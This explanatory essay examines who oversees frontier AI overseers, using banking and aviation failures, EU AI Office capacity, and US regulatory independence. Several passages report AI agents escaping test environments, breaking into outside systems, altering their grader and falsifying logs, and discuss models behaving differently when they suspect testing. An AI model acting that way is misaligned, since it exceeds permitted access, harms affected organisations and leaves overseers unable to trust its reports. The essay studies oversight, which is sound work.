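# Who oversees the overseers of frontier AI: the knowledge, independence, incentives and legitimacy of regulators and developers

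## What it means to oversee the overseers of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials in small government offices, directors on the companies' own boards, and outside testers admitted by the companies all check what the companies do. An oversight body is any person or institution whose job is to check a developer's decisions. Overseeing the overseers means finding out whether these bodies do that job and having a way to correct them when they do not.

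Other industries faced the problem of overseeing their overseers long before AI did, because it comes with a style of regulation called supervision. Under supervision, which is familiar from banking, officials can demand information from a company and have wide discretion over how to respond. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a scholarly article, argues that frontier developers should be supervised in this way because no other form of regulation can keep the benefits of AI while avoiding the risks. The article concedes that supervisors hold real power "with (at times) limited accountability or oversight", though they often use it well, and would reserve supervision for cases where the aim matters more than the danger of trusting officials with discretion. Anyone who accepts that argument for AI also needs to explain who would oversee the supervisors.

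### The chain of delegation

Most legislators, like the voters who elect them, cannot inspect an AI model, so the legislature passes a statute and leaves the detail to a regulator. The regulator sets limits for a company, whose board appoints executives. The executives direct staff, who train AI systems and hand them a growing share of the work. At each step, someone passes on a task along with some freedom in how to carry it out.

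A regulator does not appoint a company's directors. Shareholders usually do, and the directors owe their duties to the company. A board is therefore part of two lines of delegation, one from the public and one from investors, and the public and investors can want different things when the company launches a product.

The last agent in the chain of delegation is a machine. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that a UN-mandated scientific panel examined in September 2026. Between May and July of that year, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, exchanged messages across runs meant to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood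 what it meant only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues think organisations generally lose control over AI in this way, giving it up "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to say no.

People disagree about who should do which part of the oversight. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals. OpenAI's 2023 plan left most of the governing to its own teams, with some help from outside testers and a safety board shared with Microsoft. A plan from three civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, gave the work to Congress, federal agencies and independent auditors with full access to data. One weakness of in-house oversight is that it lasts only as long as the company's executives want it to. OpenAI's plan relied for part of its safety research on its Superalignment team, which the company has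 since disbanded.

### The principal–agent problem

Every link in the chain of oversight has what economists call a principal–agent problem. The principal delegates a task to an agent, who knows more about how the task is going and wants something at least slightly different. The principal cannot solve this by checking everything, because anyone with the time and skill to do that would hardly have needed to delegate.

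Overseers at every level depend on information from those they oversee. Legislators see a regulator's annual report and perhaps a hearing, but not the inspections that officials decided to skip. A regulator sees the test results that a company hands over, but the company knows which tests it ran and wants to release the model. Directors read papers that the executives wrote. Executives depend on logs that are too long for any human to read and come from AI systems that may have learned to pursue goals their developers did not intend.

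A little arithmetic helps to separate the ways in which oversight can fail. Suppose a company gains *g* by cutting a corner. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer notices, *q* the chance that the overseer acts after noticing, and *L* what the company loses when that happens. For a company that only calculates, the corner is worth cutting whenever

*g* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

If an overseer notices 90% of violations but acts on only 10% of those, the company's expected loss is 0.09 *L*. The expected loss is the same if an overseer notices only 9% of violations but always acts on them. The two overseers deter equally badly, but more inspectors would help only the second, because the first already notices most violations and fails to act on them.

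The model leaves out honest mistakes, which a low *p* also lets through and which no penalty deters. It also takes *q* as given, although the overseer chooses it and is also someone's agent. Someone therefore has to watch how the overseer chooses *q*, and someone else has to watch that person. Whether this series can end is a separate problem.

### Five conditions of working oversight

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, with something to lose if they fail. They hold that such people need information, authority, independence and time. That list includes most of the conditions discussed below. Time is part of two of them, because knowledge and authority are of little use once it is too late to reverse a decision.

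Knowledge here means the ability to find out what a developer is doing and to understand it early enough to act on it. Access to information is not enough, because an official who has every log file still knows very little if nobody on staff can interpret them.

Independence means that the overseer's judgement does not depend on the goodwill of anyone who wants a particular answer, whether that is a minister or the company, which may be paying the overseer or might later employ them.

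Independence removes reasons to ignore problems, but it doesn't give officials an incentive to look for them. An official with a secure post and no ties to industry may still neglect a case, because fighting a large company is exhausting and few people will ever trace an accident back to the official's failure to act. An oversight system therefore has to reward diligence or penalize neglect.

Authority is the power to change what happens. Its strongest form is stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a deployment or a running system. An overseer who can only advise or publish has to rely on someone else to act.

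Legitimacy concerns whether that power is justified to the people it binds, which is separate from whether it is lawful, popular or effective. A billionaire's private committee could understand AI models perfectly, owe nothing to anyone, badly want to prevent a disaster and be able to shut down every data centre on Earth. It would then meet the other four conditions, but people would still be right to ask who gave it that power. Political theorists disagree about what would count as a good answer.

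In the arithmetic, knowledge raises *p*, independence and incentive raise *q*, and authority sets the size of *L*. Since the factors multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a value near zero in another. Official inquiries have examined in detail one case in banking and one in aviation.

### Credit Suisse: a supervisor who knew

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two large global banks. In mid-March 2023, after years of scandals and a run by its clients, it came within days of insolvency. On 19 March the authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over with state support. Its supervisor was the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, FINMA.

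A lack of information was not FINMA's main problem. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), its staff received the bank's internal risk, compliance and audit reports, along with documents from board meetings. They carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act, 113 of them high-risk or critical. In 2022 they met the chair and top executives several times a month, and sometimes several times a week. From 2012 on, FINMA also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, ordered the bank to hold extra capital and restricted parts of its business. According to FINMA's press release on the report (2023), from the summer of 2022 it asked the bank to prepare for a sale of parts of its business, and later of the whole bank.

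FINMA attributes how little its extensive supervision achieved to its limited legal powers. It could not impose fines, had no regime for holding named senior managers responsible and had no general right to publish its enforcement proceedings. It could intervene in the bank's strategy only if it could show that the strategy created risks the bank had not sufficiently limited, above all with capital.

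The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024), which conducted the official inquiry, was more critical. It found that FINMA had supervised Credit Suisse intensively but with too little effect, and regretted that FINMA had never used its existing power to withdraw its recognition that the bank's conduct of business was proper. The committee also could not understand why FINMA had let the bank change how it valued its holdings in 2017 without building up substantial capital straight away. Without that concession, the committee found, the bank would have missed its capital requirements marginally in 2021 and by a wide margin in 2022. FINMA (2024) replied that it understood the criticism of how it had handled the concession. The national government observed in its response to the inquiry, *Government handling of the CS crisis* (Swiss Federal Council, 2024), that FINMA already had a broad set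 of instruments, though the government planned to add more.

So authority failed, but FINMA and the committee disagree about which part of it. FINMA's account implies that *L* was too small, and the committee's implies that *q* was too low as well. FINMA did lack powers, but its claim to have exhausted its options is hard to reconcile with an unused sanction and a voluntary concession, and an agency has an obvious interest in blaming the statute. But the committee also held the bank's directors and executives responsible for the collapse and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it, so nobody has established that a bolder FINMA would have saved the bank.

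Knowledge was also incomplete and poorly shared. According to the Federal Council, the committee noted that Credit Suisse had failed to provide some data and that the finance ministry heard of the bank's precarious state very late. The bodies above a supervisor can do little with what it knows until someone passes it on.

### The 737 MAX: a regulator who could have said no

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can stop a new airliner from entering service by withholding its certificate. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian carrier Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after take-off. The two accidents killed 346 people on board. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor misreported the angle between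 the aircraft and the oncoming air.

The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing. Under a long-standing programme, Boeing employees known as authorized representatives judge for the FAA whether a design meets the rules, while Boeing still pays them. Fierce Sensors reported in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* that 87 percent of certification work had been delegated to Boeing by 2016. Insurance Journal (2020), citing an inspector general's account, reported that the FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself, then passed the final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

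The fullest inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It traced what the representatives knew and did not pass on:

- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes four seconds. Four representatives knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
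- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. A representative agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who said yes did not know about the redesign.

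Democratic staff wrote that report, and its language is prosecutorial. The audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which a Republican transportation secretary and several members of Congress had requested, supports its central findings. The auditors found that Boeing's programme did not ensure that its representatives were adequately independent, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. They also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Credit Suisse had similarly met its formal capital and liquidity requirements, although the 2017 concession helped it meet the capital requirements.

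Evidence about pressure on the representatives is more mixed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about consequences if they reported it. The inspector general also found undue pressure in the programme during those years, but according to Insurance Journal, none of those problems related directly to work on the MAX.

In this case, the FAA's lack of independence led to its lack of knowledge. The agency relied on Boeing's own employees to watch the company, so what they saw tended to stay inside Boeing. The independence of the FAA's managers is also in doubt. The House committee documented cases, including on other Boeing aircraft, in which they overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with the company.

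The FAA's lack of knowledge explains why it certified the 737 MAX in 2017 better than it explains why it let the plane keep flying between the two crashes. The Columbian reported that the FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, when several of its engineers saw for the first time how the whole system worked. The FAA did not ground the MAX until 13 March, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

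### Who oversees frontier AI today

The offices that oversee AI are newer, and their powers are mostly weaker. The American testing centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and was renamed again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's page for the centre, it is industry's main point of contact in government for testing under voluntary agreements. It signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

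Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, in the same month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving third-party evaluators access similar to an employee's. People who work on those terms are called embedded evaluators.

| Oversight body | What it may do | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Test models by voluntary agreement; help write guidelines and voluntary standards | The Commerce Secretary; informally, also the White House |
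| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Collect reports of serious incidents; sue for penalties under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53 | The state's voters; the governor |
| AI Office (European Union) | Demand information, evaluate models and, through the European Commission, restrict a model or fine its developer | The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament; EU courts |
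| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Test models by agreement with developers; publish findings; advise ministers | The technology secretary, who answers to Parliament |
| Developers' boards | Approve or block a release; dismiss the chief executive | Shareholders; at some companies also a non-profit or a trust with power over board seats |
| Outside evaluators | Examine what the developer agrees to show; warn; publish within agreed limits | Their own boards and funders; the developer, by contract |

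CAISSI's place in the last column has shifted during 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. The report also said that three senior CAISSI staff would move to the White House and report to those two officials. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre remained a division of the Commerce Department on paper.

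## Whether regulators and developers know enough

An overseer can lack expertise, information or understanding. It lacks expertise if it employs too few people who can read technical evidence, and it lacks information if it has no right to see that evidence. Even with both, it may be unable to tell whether a model is safe, because nobody yet knows how to interpret the tests and logs. Neither more funding nor new laws can fix this lack of understanding quickly.

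The 737 MAX case seems to have been mostly a failure of information, since seeing all of MCAS earlier would probably have helped the FAA's engineers more than having extra colleagues. Overseers of frontier AI lack all three kinds of knowledge, and even the developers lack understanding.

### Expertise

The AI Office has stronger legal powers than any other body that oversees frontier AI, but news reports disagree about how many people it has to use them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published at the end of July, gives the most detailed count. It cites a Commission official who put the staff at 145 in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had put the safety unit at 36. Before either report, Henna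 Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit employed "over 40", according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

These figures all seem to describe the same unit, and turnover or different counting rules could explain a gap of a few people. Treating that unit as the whole enforcement staff is a larger mistake. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the safety and compliance units together at 71. So 36 is a fair figure for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, but only about half of the people who enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A Czech news item, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), was wrong to present 36 as the number of officials enforcing the Act across Europe.

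The figure of 160 staff also has two meanings. One is the planned size of the whole AI Office, which had just over 125 people in autumn 2025 and intended to recruit another 35, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The other is the minimum that the think tank Pour Demain recommended by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reported in May. That would slightly more than double the staff of today's two enforcement units. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 people in those units in December 2024. AI Founders attributed Pour Demain's target to an open letter from eight think tanks, probably the one that researchers and civil society groups sent to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen in the summer.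 CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories and describes the letter as a call to make full use of the new powers.

The office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but it took roughly two years to reach that size. The Commission has since proposed 38 more posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented these as an expansion already under way, but Soares noted that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

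They are probably the same posts as the roughly 40 advertised in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice for the two enforcement units. Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which can be extended to six years in total. They must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages. The Commission is recruiting lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, so it will hire fewer than 40 people who can evaluate a model.

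Pay also makes recruitment harder. Salaries in the office's 2025 job postings ran from $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax, while Transformer noted that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 it had appointed an adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and could consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

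The British government has found recruitment easier. UK AISI said it employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the civil service usually does and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. At least two AI Office staff moved to UK AISI during 2025.

American capacity is harder to quantify. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's plan to make CAISSI the main federal evaluator of frontier models. Khan thinks the government lacks three things the job requires: access to models, the newest testing methods and the kind of talent that developers employ. This slightly overstates the lack of access, since CAISSI already tests some models by agreement. The government also has classified intelligence, secure computers and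 specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, but using them to test models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, now also has to make sense of reports about AI models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the state's AI law, has since joined the office. Two other people who worked on the guide went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

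### Information

Even good experts learn little if the company chooses what they see. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervisors like those in banking, who could read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and examine products before launch, without opening a formal investigation. They would also find out about models that a company uses internally but has not announced. To give supervisors this access, a legislature could forbid companies to use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model unless they accept supervision.

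No current law on frontier AI goes that far, but the EU AI Act comes closest. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use three powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence of escalating steps:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if that information is not enough or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. It can appoint independent experts for the task and demand access to the model, including its source code.
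- Under Article 93 it can require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. According to McNeil, the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

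The AI Office's workload has grown too. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reported that the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July. Under the proposal that Christoph examined in May, the office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI systems inside very large online platforms.

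On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have drafted their documentation and checked whether their models counted as posing systemic risk. Developers of models in that category received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which cover testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers, described the office's approach up to August as very cooperative.

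In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

These requests leave the office dependent on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, complained that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a developer used or how a model scored in a test. Article 92 already provides the legal power to do this. But Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to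 start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. A small office has good reason to seek cooperation first, but developers may learn to expect nothing after the dialogue, which would lower *q*, the chance that an overseer acts on what it notices.

The Act also has a gap because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell into a legal grey area because it happened during such testing.

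California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Ziosi and colleagues call the Californian approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. They add that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

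How much regulators learn depends heavily on how officials define what companies must report. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Redactions can also keep information from officials. Under OpenAI's plan for a federal law, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on how it followed the framework and decide what to black out. An auditor would check whether the company had kept to its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator in confidence.

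Neither state law gives officials a right to test a model themselves. UK AISI and CAISI do test models, but only those that developers agree to hand over. The AI Office can demand almost anything from developers, but it has a smaller technical team than UK AISI.

### How much a small team can check

By a rough calculation, the AI Office's safety unit could give each major frontier release only eleven days of its full staff's time. Its 36 people have 7,920 person-days a year if each works 220 days. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each releases four major models or upgrades a year, the unit has 396 person-days for each of the 20 releases.

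| Team | People | Person-days a year | Person-days per release, at 20 releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 | 7,920 | 396 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71 | 15,620 | 781 |
| UK AISI, technical staff in 2025 | 90 | 19,800 | 990 |
| Pour Demain's target for 2030 | 160 | 35,200 | 1,760 |

These numbers are upper limits because they assume that staff do no other work. The AI Office's staff also follow up incidents, talk to developers, work on guidance and train new colleagues. If this takes half of the safety unit's time, 198 person-days remain for each release. The weakest assumption is the number of releases. There could plausibly be 40 a year if one counts smaller updates and Chinese developers' releases, which would halve the figures in the last column.

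The calculation also spreads releases evenly over the year, but several may arrive at once. That is a serious problem when the reviewer has a deadline. Under the blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISSI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan points out that CAISSI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if it did not finish in time.

Suppose that a review takes *W* person-days and that *S* reviewers have *D* working days before the deadline. They can finish at most

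*S* × *D* / *W*

reviews in that time. With 36 reviewers, 20 working days and 400 person-days per review, the limit is 1.8. If three developers submit models in the same month, the reviewers can examine one fully and do most of the work on another, but the third model goes out unexamined. The evaluation would have been mandatory in all three cases.

This is why Khan writes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI was the centre's name at the time). In the earlier arithmetic, *p*, the chance of noticing a violation, can be no higher than the share of releases that a reviewer can examine. A developer that wants less scrutiny can lower *p* further by answering questions slowly or by submitting a model when it knows the reviewers are busy. Adding staff solves only part of the problem, because some tests take the same time however many people work on them.

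Without the deadline, a shortage of reviewers would delay new models instead of weakening the review. A model would wait for approval as a new airliner waits for its certificate, and developers would have a reason to lobby for a better-staffed agency. Anthropic proposed something close to this eight days after OpenAI published its plan. Its proposal is based on the FAA and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. But a slow or timid agency could hold up useful products indefinitely, which is a good argument for a deadline. The question of a deadline doesn't arise under the EU AI Act, because developers can release a general-purpose model without prior approval and answer the AI Office's questions afterwards.

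### What nobody yet understands

Extra reviewers help only if the tests can measure the risks. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring two of the main risks in OpenAI's plan, loss of control over AI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. Even for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testing is further along, there are no agreed methods. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISSI would develop them later, together with the companies whose models it would measure.

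Tests also become less informative when models recognise them, because a test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Such remarks make the test results harder to rely on, but they do not show that the results were wrong, since the model may still have behaved exactly as it would elsewhere.

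Violations can be much harder to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. In a worst case, a model might break a rule 10 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of trials, it will break the rule in only 0.5 percent of them. Testers would see about one violation in 200 trials, instead of the 20 they would see if the model never suspected a test. They could not tell from that number alone whether the model was safe or had behaved well because it suspected a test.

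Testers could look at a model's records as well as its test scores, but the 2026 incident at OpenAI casts doubt on such records too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. People took some time to discover what the agents had done.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or asked |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI engineers | They saw some unauthorised communication and internet access by agents, but did not grasp its wider significance |
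| July | OpenAI | An audit revealed what the earlier signs had meant |
| Late July | The public | OpenAI confirmed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems |
| By 31 July | Anthropic | After OpenAI's disclosure it searched its own records and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth |
| 24 August | AI Office | It sent its first formal requests for information to developers |
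| 21 September | UN-mandated scientific panel | It published its analysis of the OpenAI incident |
| November | European Commission | It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of their incidents |

OpenAI's staff had built the systems and had full access to them, so they had both expertise and information in the usual sense. They still needed about two months to work out what the first signs meant. An outside evaluator who saw only what OpenAI chose to show would probably not have been faster. Inattention could explain part of the delay, if nobody at the company was responsible for following up odd traffic. In that case, a stronger incentive might have helped more than a better science of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against deriving any general ratio from one case, but they think companies should record the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it.

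Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts already in its own files and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. If we assume for simplicity that each incident left traces in only one transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3 percent chance of finding any of the four. The inspector would have needed to read about 22,000 for an even chance. At ten minutes each, that would take around 470 eight-hour working days, which is more than the AI Office's safety unit could spend on an entire release by the calculation above.

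On that scale, inspectors need software to do most of the reading and someone to check what it misses. Inspectors also need to know what to look for. Anthropic searched its transcripts for this kind of incident after OpenAI disclosed one, and a regulator could do the same much more easily than it could discover a new kind of failure. Sharing news of incidents quickly between companies may therefore be among the best uses of the reporting duties in SB 53 and the AI Act.

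### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of model. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review. The team must define the review in advance, and the review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do and what remains unexplained. They propose measuring the time to check a model rather than the time to understand it because a review can be finished, whereas nobody knows when they will fully understand a model.

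Checking a model is not necessarily faster than building one. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that developers will build up "review debt" by training or releasing a new model before anyone has dealt with the important doubts about the previous one. For example, if a developer has a new model ready every three months and a single team needs four months to review each, the team will finish its first review in month 7 and its fourth in month 19, when the sixth model has already been ready for a month.

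A second review team would stop this queue from growing, but each review would still take four months and end a month after the next model was ready. If reviews cannot go faster, the only way to have their results in time is to delay the next step.

For that reason the proposal adds a rule to the two numbers. The developer would announce in advance what it must do before taking the next step: which evaluations to complete, which doubts to resolve or openly accept, and which incidents to review. Eventually an outside supervisor would keep both clocks and check whether the developer had met its conditions. Until one exists, the developer would keep the clocks itself and disclose that it does.

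The numbers would be easy to manipulate. A developer could start counting building time late, or define the review so narrowly that it left out the difficult questions. The comparison also wouldn't directly measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. But it could still reveal a trend. If a developer's building time fell from a year to three months while its reviews still took four months, outsiders would know that its checking was falling behind, without learning anything about how the model works. A company could start publishing the numbers without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and would give away little of commercial value.

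### Whether an overseer must match what it oversees

Some people think overseeing frontier AI is hopeless because an overseer must be at least as capable as whatever it oversees. They argue that to judge whether a system is safe, you must be able to follow what it does. A more capable system can do things you can't follow, and may even hide them, so your approval means nothing. The same reasoning applies to a regulator facing a company with far better engineers.

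This argument has some merit. The UN panel warned that safeguards designed today may fail once AI systems can understand them and plan around them. If the argument is right, it counts against developers overseeing their own AI as much as against state oversight, because developers have no advantage over regulators here. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

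Wills defends regulators by arguing that supervision builds the expertise it needs. Governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, drugs and other fields in which companies know more than officials do. Supervisors learn over the years by reading internal documents and talking to engineers, and they can compare several companies, whereas an engineer usually sees only one. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. Later, if they found serious risks, they could delay deployments, require changes or even revoke licences. Wills adds that regulators can offer recruits a public purpose and real decisions, which may partly compensate for lower pay.

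This reply works better for the gap between regulator and company than for the gap between people and machines. It also depends on staff staying. The AI Office is hiring people on one-year contracts that must end after six years at most, and some of them will take what they have learned to the companies or to another government. Wills acknowledges the difference in pay and the danger that supervisors become too deferential to the industry. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date faster. Most of what an official learns about banks in ten years can still be useful in the eleventh, but a specialist in testing AI models has to relearn part of the job with every generation. Supervision does build expertise, but whether it does so fast enough depends on the conditions of employment and on how quickly developers release new models.

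Another reply is that checking can be easier than building. If someone tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication, although finding the factors yourself would have taken much longer. You don't need to be the better mathematician, because the answer is easy to check.

Officials can check some claims by AI developers without matching a model's abilities or knowing how to train one. They can check whether a company ran the pre-release tests it promised, whether it reported an incident on time and, with the right records, how much computing power it used. They can also confirm that a safeguard has failed, since one example is enough.

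A claim that a model is safe covers everything the model might do, including in situations that nobody has tried. Passing many tests does not prove the claim, especially if the model recognised them as tests. An overseer can make the developer responsible for supporting the claim and reject it if the evidence is weak. Doing so takes judgement more than superior intelligence. But an overseer that insisted on proof would have to refuse every frontier model, because nobody, including the engineers who trained it, can yet prove that a model is not hiding what it can do.

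## Independence from the government of the day

Because nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, overseers have to rely on judgement, which pressure can distort. A minister might want to hear that a national champion's new model is harmless, or that a critic's model is dangerous. If an overseer gives in, outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from an honest mistake, since the evidence was ambiguous.

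### Five ways to control an overseer

The government of the day is the current leadership of the executive, which may be a president, a cabinet or, in the EU, the college of commissioners. Its control over an oversight body depends on who appoints the body's head, who can dismiss them, who sets the budget, who can give the body instructions and who decides what it publishes.

A body can be free in some of these respects and dependent in others. A director with a ten-year term can still run out of money, and a well-funded institute with a secure director is of limited use if the minister doesn't publish its reports. Dismissal probably matters most, because a government that can replace the director at will seldom needs other means of control. It may not even have to use the power, since an official who expects to be dismissed over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it without being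 told to.

In the earlier arithmetic, a small budget lowers *p*, the chance of noticing a violation, while instructions and the threat of dismissal lower *q*, the chance of acting on it. Control over publication stops everyone else from finding out that *q* has fallen.

### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, the standard way to protect American regulators from dismissal was to put an agency under several commissioners, usually from both parties, with fixed terms. The president could remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

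The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of any failing and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, judging companies in its own hearings and suing them in federal court. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A federal AI regulator with stop authority would almost certainly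 fit that description.

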